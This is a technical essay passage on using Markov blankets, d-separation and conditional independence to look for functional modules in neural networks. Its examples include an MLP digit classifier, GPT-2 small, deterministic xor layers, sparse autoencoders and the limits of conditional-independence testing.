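| One first-layer hidden unit | all pixels, rest of its layer, second hidden layer | 1,039 | 10 |
| One second-layer hidden unit | first hidden layer, rest of its layer, outputs | 265 | 784 |
| One output | second hidden layer | 128 | 921 |
| Half of each hidden layer | everything else | 922 | 0 |

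The last row is the most relevant to finding modules, because a group that does a job of its own would probably need units in both hidden layers. Suppose a candidate module has 64 units from each. Its first-layer units have all the pixels as parents and have arrows to the other half of the second layer. Its second-layer units have arrows from the other half of the first layer and to every output. The blanket therefore contains all 922 remaining units, leaving none outside it to be separated from the module.

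In the burglar alarm network, grouping variables could shrink the blanket, because interactions between the group's members became internal to the group. Here, the blanket of a group of just two units, one from each hidden layer, contains all 1,048 other units. The results would be slightly better in a deeper network, where the blanket of a candidate made up of half of each of layers 3, 4 and 5 would screen it off from layers 1 and 7. But that blanket would still include the other half of layers 3, 4 and 5.

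Removing most of a network's connections can still leave a neuron with a large blanket. If Filan and colleagues had pruned their digit networks at random, a neuron in a middle layer would keep about 26 of its 256 parents and 26 of its 256 children. But it would still share at least one child with about 236 of the 255 other neurons in its layer, so its blanket would fall only from 767 units to about 287. Training can remove weights more selectively than random pruning does.

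A less demanding test is to look for a set that separates two chosen groups, ignoring all other variables. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (2019) deals with minimal separators of this kind. The whole first hidden layer is such a separator for the two halves of the second hidden layer, provided that the outputs, which are colliders, stay unknown. The two halves of the full hidden network have no separator, because arrows run directly from each half into the other and no set of known variables can block a direct arrow.

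### GPT-2 small

In a transformer, a component's output feeds directly into later layers, not just the next one. Because components only add to the residual stream, each one's input contains a contribution from every component before it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The graph therefore has arrows between layers that are far apart, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out.

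GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers. If each of these 156 components is a node, there are 12,090 pairs, and arrows join 11,298 of them. The other 792 are pairs of heads in the same layer, which run in parallel. These heads are still in each other's blankets, because the last MLP layer reads from all 155 other components, which makes any two of them parents of the same child. Every component's blanket therefore contains all the other components.

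Finer graphs have more arrows but the same problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts about 32,000 arrows in GPT-2 small, because it gives each head separate query, key and value inputs and adds nodes for the embeddings and the output. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a separate node for each token position, which raises the average on one task to about 593,000 arrows, and to 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B. Any two components in the first 11 layers of GPT-2 small, whatever their positions, still both feed the last layer's heads at the final position.

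Most of these arrows matter little for any single task. Conmy and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Their algorithm deletes an arrow if replacing its signal with the signal from a different prompt barely changes the output. It kept 68 arrows. A blanket read from those arrows would be small, but it would not be a blanket of the whole network, because the deleted arrows still carry signals that make components depend on one another.

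### The cuts that do separate

A whole layer is a good blanket. In the digit classifier, the 128 units of the first hidden layer separate the 784 pixels from the 138 units that come later. The second hidden layer separates the 912 units before it from the ten outputs.

Every set that d-separates a pixel from an output must contain a complete hidden layer. If a set leaves out at least one unit from each hidden layer, a path can run from any pixel through the omitted units to any output. That path is a chain with no known unit on it, so it stays open.

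*NeuCEPT* (2022) uses cuts of this type. It treats the layers as a Markov chain and searches each layer for the smallest set of neurons that screens off the output from the rest. The wiring alone would give the entire layer, so the method has to find the smaller set from recorded activations. Its proof assumes that only one smallest set exists, which may not hold when neurons are interchangeable. When the method works, it identifies neurons that matter for the output, but it doesn't divide them into parts with different functions.

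In the graph of GPT-2 small's components, no layer separates the components before it from those after it, because the earliest heads have arrows straight to the last ones. Those long arrows depend partly on how the analyst draws the graph. Conmy and colleagues mention that the software keeps a running total instead of computing each long connection separately. If the analyst treats that running total, the residual stream, as a variable, its value between two layers separates everything before it from everything after it.

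The cut must include the stream at every token position, because attention heads also read from earlier positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains. Leaving out one position would usually leave an open path between later heads and the components that wrote there. For a 100-token text, the blanket contains 76,800 numbers.

When the graph includes the stream, a head's blanket no longer contains heads from other layers. It consists of the stream that the head reads, the stream just after the attention step, and the 11 other heads in its layer. The blanket of a group of heads from several layers includes the stream around each head, unless the stream belongs to the group.

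All these cuts separate what the network computes early from what it computes late. They exist in any network of the same design, including one with random weights, so they can't reveal anything that training has built. A functional module would more likely run through several layers, next to other modules that work on the same input.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, provides evidence that groups of heads do run in that direction. For each head in GPT-2 small and each head in a later layer, Wang measured how well the directions the first writes to match those the second reads from:

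C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

Here W is the writer's matrix, R is the reader's, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. C lies between 0 and 1, and for randomly oriented heads C² averages 1/768. A head can read through its queries, keys or values, which gave 28,512 candidate links. Wang selected the 1,051 that were exceptionally strong for their type and for the number of layers between the heads.

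A clustering algorithm divided the linked heads into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Wang froze the outputs of these 30 heads at their average values and gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy. This removed 94.7 per cent of the model's advantage on the copied part. Freezing random sets with as many heads in each layer as the community removed a median of 1.9 per cent, and freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent.

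This is a good candidate for a module, and dividing the model by layer would split it. But its Markov blanket in the graph of components is the whole rest of the model, because the links that Wang did not select are still present, though weaker than the others.

### Blankets made of messages

In *The Telephone Theorem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth uses a variant of the blanket that applies to arrows. The blanket is the set of messages on the arrows that cross a line drawn through a causal graph, where each message is the value of the node that sends it. Once these values are known, the remaining variables on one side of the line are independent of those on the other. This is because any path between the sides must cross along some arrow, and the sender of that arrow can't be a collider on the path.

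The usual blanket is a special case, in which the line goes around a variable and its children. In the burglar alarm network, a line around Burglary and Alarm crosses the arrow from Earthquake to Alarm and the arrows from Alarm to the two callers. The messages are the values of Earthquake and Alarm, which together are Burglary's blanket. This also helps explain why a child's other parents belong in the blanket.

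Every line gives a blanket in this sense, so we should judge a line by how few messages cross it. Wentworth's example is a box that someone closes and later opens. The inside can interact with the outside only through the walls, or through the state of the box when it is closed and when it is opened, which act as walls in time. A module that spans several layers is like this box, with its first and last layers as the walls in time. In a dense network, those walls work well, but many connections cross the module's sides between them.

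In the digit classifier, a line around the module containing half of each hidden layer crosses 59,008 arrows, exactly half of the network's arrows. They carry the values of 976 units, including all 128 members of the module, so the module has no interior units to screen off. A line between the two hidden layers crosses 16,384 arrows, but these carry the values of only 128 units.

The theorem concerns a long series of nested blankets, each of which separates all the previous ones from those that follow. Information about the first blanket can only stay the same or decrease from one to the next, so it must approach a limit. Wentworth proves that the information that remains in the limit depends on quantities that stay constant from blanket to blanket. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the positions of the molecules, while the total energy stays the same. A network has too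 few layers for a theorem about limits to guarantee much. But the theorem suggests a different target for analysis, namely quantities that pass through many layers unchanged. These may be spread over many units and need not correspond to a distinct group of units.

### Arrows that disappear for some inputs

So far each arrow has counted for every input, even if it often transmits nothing. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper that first appeared in 1996, relax this. X and Y are independent given Z in the context c, where c is one particular assignment of values to some other variables, when

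P(x | z, c, y) = P(x | z, c)

for all x, y and z with P(y, z, c) > 0. Ordinary conditional independence would require this for every possible value of c.

Suppose the burglar alarm runs on mains electricity and can't ring during a power cut. With the power on, Burglary's blanket still contains Alarm and Earthquake. During a power cut, the alarm is silent whatever happens, and Burglary is independent of everything else. A blanket that works in both contexts has to contain Alarm, Earthquake and Power, so it is larger than the blanket for either context.

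Boutilier and colleagues turn this into a procedure. An arrow from a parent to a child is vacuous in a context if the child no longer depends on the parent in that context. The analyst deletes all vacuous arrows and then applies d-separation to the remaining graph, treating the context as known. Every independence found this way holds in that context, and no method that uses only the graph and the list of vacuous arrows could guarantee any others.

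The paper's idea carries over to ReLUs, units that replace negative sums with zero, although it does not discuss neural networks. A ReLU with a negative sum is off, and its outgoing arrows carry no signal. If an image turns on only 32 of the 128 units in each hidden layer of the digit classifier, the blanket of an active second-layer unit shrinks from 265 units to 32 + 10 + 31 = 73.

A smaller blanket isn't necessarily a better boundary. The active units are still fully connected from layer to layer, so a group with half of the active units in each hidden layer has every other active unit in its blanket, along with all the pixels and outputs. Looking at one context helps separate groups only if the right units are off in it. If one group of units were active only on Chinese text and another only on computer code, then on Chinese text the first group's blanket would contain nothing from the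 second. Over a mixed collection of texts, the groups would be dependent again, because activity in one would be evidence that the other is off.

But whether a ReLU is off depends on its own parents, whereas the power supply doesn't depend on burglaries. Learning that the ReLU is off reveals that its parents' weighted sum was negative, and like any knowledge about a common child, this can make the parents dependent. The reduced graph is safe to use for a set of inputs so similar that no unit switches on or off among them, since the on/off states then carry no information. The resulting blanket is very local, and a different set of images may need another one.

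In GPT-2 the arrows don't even disappear, because its MLP neurons use a smoother activation function that almost never gives exactly zero, and each attention head gives at least a little weight to every position it can read. To find context-specific blankets, an analyst would have to choose a threshold below which a signal counts as absent.

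## When every activation is a function of the input

The blankets that an analyst reads from a network's wiring are valid, but smaller ones exist. In the digit classifier, a module made of half of each hidden layer has all 922 remaining units in its wiring blanket, though the 784 pixels alone also form a blanket. The pixels determine every activation in the module, so given the pixels, those activations share no information with any other unit. The same is true of every other group of hidden units, however the units connect.

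### Screening off becomes determining

Let U(T | M) be the conditional entropy of T given M, which is the average number of bits of uncertainty about T that remain once M is known. Conditional mutual information is a difference between two such quantities:

I(T; rest | M) = U(T | M) − U(T | M, rest)

Suppose the system includes the network's inputs, and T does not. M and the rest together then contain the inputs, which fix T, so the last term is zero and

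I(T; rest | M) = U(T | M)

In a deterministic network, M is therefore a Markov blanket of T exactly when the values of M determine the values of T. In the burglar alarm network, by contrast, Alarm and Earthquake screen off Burglary while leaving it uncertain, because the two callers provide no further information about Burglary once Alarm and Earthquake are known.

Some sets of units qualify as Markov blankets for uninteresting reasons. Suppose an analyst records activations on 10,000 images at full precision, and one neuron has a different value for each image. That value identifies the image, which determines every other activation. On those images, the neuron is a blanket for every group of units that excludes it, including groups it has no connection to.

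### A cause that looks irrelevant

The difficulty already appears in a chain X → Y → Z where Y = f(X). Let X be 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, let Y record whether X is at least 2, and let Z copy Y with an error in 10 per cent of cases. Y causes Z, and they share 0.53 bits. But anyone who knows X also knows Y, so

I(Y; Z | X) = 0

In a chain X → Y → Z where Y is a function of X, Y is independent of Z given X, although Y causes Z. No conditioning set can block a direct arrow, so d-separation does not imply this independence, and faithfulness fails. *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper, 2026) gives such a chain as a common way for faithfulness to fail in practice. Many methods for learning a graph from data delete the arrow between two variables if conditioning on some set of other variables makes them independent. Given a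 trained network's inputs and activations, such a method could delete every arrow between hidden units.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that violations need a coincidence. If someone draws the probabilities of a Bayesian network at random from a continuous range, the chance of a violation is zero. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines informally describe the assumption as the claim that independences come from causal structure and not from "accidents of parameter values". But a deterministic unit's conditional probabilities are all 0 or 1 by design, and the random draw has no chance of producing such values. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, point out that standard methods give each variable its own noise source, so that no variable can be a function of the others.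 Hidden units in a standard trained network have no such noise source.

### Two boundaries in one layer

A network with two input bits, A and B, shows what happens to the boundary. The bits are independent fair coin flips. A hidden layer computes H1 = A, H2 = B and H3 = A xor B, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The output O is also A xor B.

| A | B | H1 | H2 | H3 | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
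| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Within the hidden layer, the output O has two Markov boundaries, {H3} and {H1, H2}, which share no units. H3 equals O, so H1 and H2 add no information once H3 is known, and removing H3 leaves an empty set and one bit of uncertainty about O. H1 and H2 together determine O, so H3 adds no information once both are known, and removing either one also leaves one bit of uncertainty.

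The intersection property would rule this out, and it fails here:

- O is independent of {H1, H2} given H3.
- O is independent of H3 given {H1, H2}.
- O is not independent of {H1, H2, H3} together, because they share one bit.

If the property held, the first two statements would make the third one false.

Suppose every unit takes the absolute value of its weighted sum, so that H3 = |A − B|. A "copying" network could give the output unit weights of 0, 0 and 1 on the three hidden units, so that O = |H3|. A "comparing" network could use weights of 1, −1 and 0, so that O = |H1 − H2|. Both networks produce the activations in the table above for every input, so recording activations cannot show which hidden units the output unit uses. Changing H3 by hand would show this, because the output changes with it only in the copying network. The weights also show it here, but only because some of them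 are exactly zero, which is rare in a dense trained network.

Including A and B among the variables gives the output more boundaries, for a total of five: {H3} and the four pairs that combine A or H1 with B or H2.

The example contains another violation of faithfulness, which is easier to remove. H1 alone shares no information with the output, O, because B is fair. If B were 1 in 51 per cent of cases, H1 and O would share about 0.0003 bits. The two boundaries within the layer would remain, as they do for any distribution in which all four inputs can occur.

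### When a boundary is unique

Suppose M and N are both blankets of the output within some layer, and every combination of the layer's values can occur. Changing the units outside M while holding M fixed cannot change the probability of any output, and the same is true of N. Only units in both sets can therefore affect the probability of any output, so the overlap of M and N is also a blanket. If there were two different boundaries, their overlap would be a blanket smaller than at least one of them. But a boundary is a blanket from which nothing can be removed, so the output has only one boundary within the layer.

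This argument only works if some units can change while others stay fixed. That fails in the xor layer, where H1 can't change with H3 fixed unless H2 changes too. Whether the output is a deterministic function of the layer doesn't matter. The boundary is still unique when the activations being conditioned on are not functions of one another, as long as they also don't partly overlap in what they encode. Suppose two units each encode whether an image is bright or dark, along with a separate coin flip. Neither unit is a function of the other, but if the output is the image's brightness, either unit alone is a boundary. The boundary is guaranteed to be unique, whatever the output computes, exactly when no varying quantity can be worked out from each of two disjoint sets of units, even with other units held fixed.

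A narrow layer may meet this condition. The first hidden layer of the digit classifier computes 128 weighted sums from 784 pixels, and the arithmetic doesn't make any of these sums a function of the others. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small cannot meet it as easily, because it computes 3,072 sums from the 768 numbers in the residual stream. Any 768 of these sums with linearly independent weights determine the other 2,304. The condition fails outright across layers, since each unit in the classifier's second hidden layer is a function of the first layer. A unique boundary is therefore hardest to get for a module that spans several layers.

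### A separation rule for deterministic nodes

In 1990 Geiger, Verma and Pearl published D-separation (with a capital D), a stronger rule than d-separation for reading independences off a graph. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013), written in the 1980s, states the rule under the name ID-separation. A set of known variables blocks a path if it blocks it under ordinary d-separation or if it determines the value of a node on the path. In the chain X → Y → Z, knowing X determines Y, so the path from Y to Z is blocked. The rule therefore shows that Y and Z are independent given X, which d-separation misses.

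*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) turns the rule into a procedure. For each deterministic node outside the known set, the analyst replaces the arrows leaving that node with arrows from its parents, then applies an ordinary separation test. If no hidden unit of the digit classifier is in the known set, the procedure replaces all the wiring between layers with an arrow from each of the 784 pixels to each of the 266 later units, 208,544 arrows in all. This graph represents the independences correctly, but any two networks with the same layer sizes give the same graph, so it contains no information about modules.

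In the xor example, the rule does better if the analyst draws only the arrows with nonzero weights. In the copying network, {H3} passes. {H1, H2} fails because the rule uses the fact that A and B determine H3, but not the fact that H1 and H2 reveal A and B, which depends on the functions the units compute. In the comparing network, {H1, H2} passes and {H3} fails. The rule therefore matches the mechanism in both networks, but only because the analyst already supplied that mechanism by choosing which arrows to draw. {A, B} also passes in both networks, so the boundary is still not unique once the inputs count as variables. If all three hidden units have arrows to the output, as in a dense network, the only set of hidden units that passes is the whole layer.

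### Listing equivalent sets

Lemeire and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a search should detect and record such ambiguities. Two sets are information equivalent for a target if both hold information about it and knowing either one makes the other superfluous. In the xor layer, {H3} and {H1, H2} are information equivalent for the output.

Listing the alternatives is better than picking one boundary arbitrarily, but the list isn't a partition, and it can be long. Compiling it also takes a lot of computation. A search that tests units one at a time finds H3 but misses H1 and H2, because neither of them alone shares any information with the output. Testing combinations would catch them, but a layer of 128 units has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 triples. Yang and colleagues also object that most methods of this type come without an account of how much of the true structure they can recover.

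Sometimes outside knowledge settles the choice. In *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) combine measurements from several river catchments. A label for the catchment fixes its altitude, so conditioning on the label would make altitude look irrelevant to the river's flow. Their method tests altitude and similar variables first, then checks whether the label adds anything. This order makes sense because the label is only for bookkeeping and could not cause anything. H1, H2 and H3 are all real units, so they can't be ranked this way. Preferring the simplest relation would favour H3, because the output would only need to copy it, but this would be the wrong answer for the comparing network.

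### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) proves that no graph can represent these independences in some deterministic systems. In its example, X is a list of numbers, Y is the mean of the list, and Z is the mean plus independent noise. Z is independent of X given Y, because only the mean affects Z. Z is also independent of Y given X, because the list fixes its mean. But Z depends on X and Y together.

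A graph is a perfect map of a distribution if its d-separations are exactly the distribution's independences. A perfect map here would have to separate Z from X given Y, and Z from Y given X. D-separation obeys the intersection property in every graph, so the graph would also separate Z from X and Y together. But Z is not independent of X and Y jointly, so no perfect map exists. The same proof works for the xor layer, with O in place of Z, {H1, H2} in place of X and H3 in place of Y.

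Garrabrant and colleagues add that D-separation does not cover their example either. But the rule as Verma and Pearl word it seems to cover the example, since X determines Y and Y is on the path to Z. The disagreement appears to be about whether the end of a path counts as a node on it.

Their alternative starts from independent factors, such as separate coin flips, and treats every variable as a function of them. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Conditioning on an event can make factors dependent, as learning that two coins match does, and a history that contains one of these factors must then contain the others. Two variables are structurally independent given Z if their histories share no factor, whatever the value of Z. The main theorem is that this holds exactly when the variables are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution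 that keeps the factors independent.

In the xor network the factors are A and B. Given H3 = 0, A and B must match, so the history of H1 grows to {A, B}. The output is now constant, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of {H1, H2} given H3. Given H1 and H2, everything is constant, so the output is also structurally independent of H3. H1 and O are structurally dependent because they share the factor A, so their independence under fair coins does not count as structural independence.

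So the theory describes the xor layer correctly and confirms that both boundaries are real. It gives no way to choose between them, because a history depends on which function of the input a unit computes and not on how the network computes it, so the copying and comparing networks have identical histories. Garrabrant and colleagues also define an order in time, in which one variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. H3 and O have the same history, so neither comes strictly first, although H3 is in an earlier layer.

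To use the method, someone has to find the factors. Pixels can't serve as factors because neighbouring pixels are dependent. Every distribution has a trivial model in which the whole input is one factor, but then all varying activations have the same history. A useful model of the digit classifier would need independent quantities behind the images, perhaps the digit, its slant and the thickness of the pen. These may not be independent in real handwriting. Garrabrant and colleagues mention neural network interpretability as an application that interests them but do not develop it.

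### Coarse-grained activations

An analyst can also try to remove the determinism, for example by sorting each activation into a few bins. The exact values of H1 and H2 may determine H3, but knowing only whether each is high or low leaves H3 uncertain. Binning also prevents a single neuron from identifying the image.

Suppose two inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. H1 and H2 copy them, H3 is their sum, and the output is 1 if the sum is above 1. With exact values there are again two boundaries, {H3} and {H1, H2}. Now suppose the analyst records only whether H1 and H2 are above 0.5 and whether H3 is above some cut-off.

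With a cut-off of 1, the binned H3 equals the output, and {H3} is the only boundary. The binned H1 and H2 aren't enough, because when one is high and the other low, there is a 50% chance that the sum is above 1. With a cut-off of 1.5, the only boundary is {H1, H2}. The binned H3 can then be high only if H1 and H2 both are, and in that case the output is certain to be 1. Moving one cut-off replaces the boundary with a disjoint one in the same network, so the boundary depends on the binning.

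A complete hidden layer screens off the inputs from everything later, but the same layer binned into high and low values usually does not, because later units respond to the exact values. Keeping the exact values alongside the binned ones doesn't help, because each binned value is a function of the exact one. Binning also doesn't help with the xor layer, whose activations are already bits.

### Added noise

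Noise can fill in the missing combinations of values only if it is added in the right place. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, study an xor whose output sometimes flips at random. Each input is still independent of the output, and the two inputs are informative about it only together. Noise on the output also doesn't restore uniqueness, because H3 is still a function of H1 and H2.

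The table gives the output's boundary within the hidden layer when noise flips each listed bit independently in, say, 10 per cent of cases. Noise added to a recording changes only the analyst's copy of the activation, whereas noise added during the run changes the activation itself and therefore the value the output unit receives.

| Where the noise is | Copying network | Comparing network |
|---|---|---|
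| Nowhere, or on the output only | {H3} or {H1, H2} | {H3} or {H1, H2} |
| Recording of H3 | {H1, H2} | {H1, H2} |
| Recordings of H1 and H2 | {H3} | {H3} |
| Recordings of all three | {H1, H2, H3} | {H1, H2, H3} |
| All three units, during the run | {H3} | {H1, H2} |

Noise on the recordings makes the boundary unique but arbitrary. It consists of whichever units were measured more accurately, and it is the same for both networks. With noise on all three recordings, H3 provides 0.53 bits about the output, and H1 and H2 add another 0.12 only because a second imperfect measurement helps.

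Only adding noise during the run distinguishes the two networks, and it gives the right answer at any flip rate strictly between 0 and 1. It works because the noise is a crude form of intervention, changing activations independently of their causes. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, argue that interventions should take precedence over tests of conditional independence for learning causal structure. However, the boundary found this way belongs to a noisy version of the network, which behaves differently. At a flip rate of 10 per cent, the copying network gives the wrong output in 10 per cent of cases and the comparing network in 18 per cent. A large model might respond to unfamiliar activations in ways never seen in normal use.

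A unique boundary doesn't guarantee faithfulness. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) describes an output that indicates whether the sum of three fair bits is odd, with an error in 10 per cent of cases. Every combination of values can occur, and the three bits are the only boundary. But no single bit or pair of bits shares any information with the output, so a search has to consider all three at once.

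In a dense network, noise during the run brings back the original problem. If every unit of the digit classifier has its own noise, and no influences happen to cancel, the boundary of a first-layer unit is again the blanket read from the wiring, which contains nearly every other unit. The analyst would have to ignore weak dependences, and their strength depends on the noise. Consider a unit whose activation affects a later unit through a weight w, where the later unit is in the straight part of its curve. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviations s₁ in the earlier unit and s₂ in the later one, then, given the earlier unit's parents and the later unit's other parents, the two share

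½ · log₂(1 + w² · s₁² / s₂²)

bits. For a weight of 0.1 and equal noise, this is about 0.007 bits, which most cut-offs would discard. If the earlier unit has ten times as much noise as the later one, the same weight gives half a bit.

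## Estimating blankets from recorded activations

How strongly two activations depend on each other varies with the noise and with the analyst's cut-offs. It also varies with the quantities that the analyst treats as variables. Suppose a layer encodes two independent fair bits, s₁ and s₂, in two neurons:

n₁ = s₁ + s₂ and n₂ = s₁ − s₂

| s₁ | s₂ | n₁ | n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
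| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The two features, s₁ and s₂, share 0 bits of information. The neurons, n₁ and n₂, have 1.5 bits of entropy each and 2 bits jointly, so they share 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. The Markov boundary of s₁ within the layer is therefore the empty set if we take the features as the variables, but the boundary of n₁ is {n₂} if we take the neurons.

Now suppose that one unit in the next layer uses only s₁ and another uses only s₂. The network has two modules with nothing passing between them when we describe it in terms of features. These modules disappear when we describe the same computation in terms of neurons, because each later unit depends on both n₁ and n₂.

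There is some reason to prefer neurons as the variables in an MLP layer, because the network applies its activation function to each neuron separately. This reason doesn't apply to a transformer's residual stream. Leaving aside the rescaling steps, an analyst could rotate the stream's coordinates and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the network's outputs. However, the dependences between individual coordinates would generally change.

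### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A rotation then can't give each feature its own coordinate.

Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. A ReLU that reads along the first direction outputs 1 when only the first feature is active. When only the second or third is active, its input is −0.5, so it correctly outputs 0. When the first two are active together, it outputs 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, but at least one of the two neurons must respond to more than one feature.

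A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It computes a long list of features z from the activations h, then rebuilds the activations from the features:

z = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty that keeps most entries of z at zero. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers, but a sparse one can use many more numbers than its input has, as long as few are active at once. One published set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small computes 32,768 features from 768 numbers at each location.

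If each feature stands for one property of the input, a group of features is a better candidate for a module than a group of neurons. But the features are still functions of 768 numbers and can't all vary freely, so their Markov boundaries may not be unique.

### The path through the reconstruction error

A feature dictionary's reconstruction ĥ is never exact. The true activation is h = ĥ + e, where e is the error, and the network's later layers take h as input. Information that the dictionary misses can therefore pass from an early module to a later one through e. When it does, the two modules remain dependent even given every feature at the layer between them.

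The part of an activation that the dictionary misses can carry a lot of information even if it accounts for little of the variance. Suppose an activation equals 50s₁ + s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are again independent fair bits, and the dictionary contains only s₁. The reconstruction explains 2,500/2,501 of the variance, or 99.96 per cent. If an early module computes s₂ and a later one uses it, the two modules still share one full bit of information after conditioning on every feature in the dictionary.

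Something similar happens in real models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96 per cent of the activation variance. Most of that variance lies along a single direction, which the autoencoders reproduce almost perfectly, but they leave 33 per cent of the variance in other directions unexplained. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which uses Google's Gemma-2-2B, the unexplained share of variance on the task prompts ranges from 6 per cent at the first layer to 53 per cent at layer 22.

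These percentages do not convert into bits. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, warns that researchers use "dark matter" for several measures of what autoencoders miss, including shares of variance and shares of attributed influence, and that the values are not interchangeable. The cause of the error is uncertain. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesizes that much of it consists of ordinary features that the autoencoder has not learned, in which case a better dictionary would help. The survey also mentions a fit by Engels and colleagues in which part of the error stays constant, but they do not determine why.

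Adding e to the blanket would block the path. But e has as many dimensions as h, and e and the features together determine h exactly. The analyst would be using the whole residual stream as the blanket again, which separates earlier layers from later ones in any transformer.

### Reading blankets from correlations

After choosing the variables, the analyst has to estimate their blankets from a finite number of recorded runs. This is easy if the variables are jointly Gaussian, because the entry for two variables in the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) is zero exactly when they are conditionally independent given all the others.

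In the chain A → B → C, let A have variance 1, let B be A plus independent noise of variance 1, and let C be B plus independent noise of variance 1. The precision matrix is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The zero shows that A and C are independent given B, although they are correlated. The Markov boundary of a group consists of every outside variable that has a nonzero entry with at least one member, so one matrix gives the boundary of every possible group.

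This method fails on a trained network if some activations are exact linear functions of others, because the covariance matrix then has no inverse. The analyst can make the matrix invertible by adding a small constant to its diagonal, but this amounts to adding noise to the recordings, and the choice of noise can change the estimated blankets.

Nonlinearity causes the other problem. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and Y = X², the two have zero correlation, although X determines Y and they share 0.92 bits. The neurons s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ are uncorrelated too, but share one bit. Linear methods can also report direct dependences that don't exist. Suppose X and Y are each Z² plus independent noise, and Z is symmetric around zero. X and Y are independent given Z, but a linear method can't use Z to predict either of them, so it reports a direct dependence.

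A more flexible approach predicts X from Z and Y from Z with a nonlinear regression, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, show that this can give the wrong answer even when both regressions are perfect. Let X = Z · N₁ and Y = Z · N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard Gaussians. X and Y are independent given Z, but the best prediction of each from Z is zero, so the errors are X and Y themselves. Both tend to be large in magnitude when Z is far from zero, so a test for any dependence between the errors would wrongly reject conditional independence.

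Their own test avoids this false alarm by checking only whether the errors are correlated. It is valid if the regressions are accurate enough that the product of their mean squared errors shrinks faster than one over the number of samples. However, it misses some dependences, such as a correlation that averages to zero because it is positive for some values of Z and negative for others.

### No test works in general

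Shah and Peters also prove that no test can avoid such trade-offs entirely. If a test has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting dependence for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it has at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting dependence for any continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5 per cent of the time.

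*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why conditional independence is hard to test. Let Z be a Gaussian number, and let X and Y each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of Z, plus separate noise. X and Y are independent given Z, because that digit is all they have in common, but in the data they appear strongly dependent and Z appears irrelevant. For any given test, every conditionally dependent distribution has a counterpart like this that the test can't distinguish from it. A test that protects against false alarms on all the counterparts therefore can't detect the real dependence.

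The theorem has exceptions. If Z takes only a few values, the analyst can split the data by the value of Z and run an ordinary independence test on each part. A valid and useful test also exists if the analyst knows the distribution of X given Z or assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y changes smoothly with Z.

Recordings can in principle be split by activation value, because activations have finite precision. But a list of hundreds of activations almost never repeats exactly, which leaves one recording for each value. The distribution of some activations given others is also unknown, because it depends on the distribution of inputs. The remaining option is to assume that activations are smoothly related. This assumption is also useful in a deterministic network, where a neuron whose exact value identifies every image is technically a blanket for everything else. Such a neuron has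 an erratic relation to most other activations, so a method that assumes smoothness would reject it as a blanket. The result then describes what a smooth function of the activations can predict, which differs from the exact definition of a blanket.

In practice, most false alarms come from regression errors, which He and colleagues identify in a widely used family of tests. If the predictions of X and Y both miss the same part of Z's influence, the prediction errors are correlated even though Z screens X off from Y. Making the test more sensitive to the role of Z helps it find real dependence but can also produce more false alarms. An analyst looking for a blanket may then include unnecessary units because of false alarms, or leave out necessary ones when the test misses a dependence.

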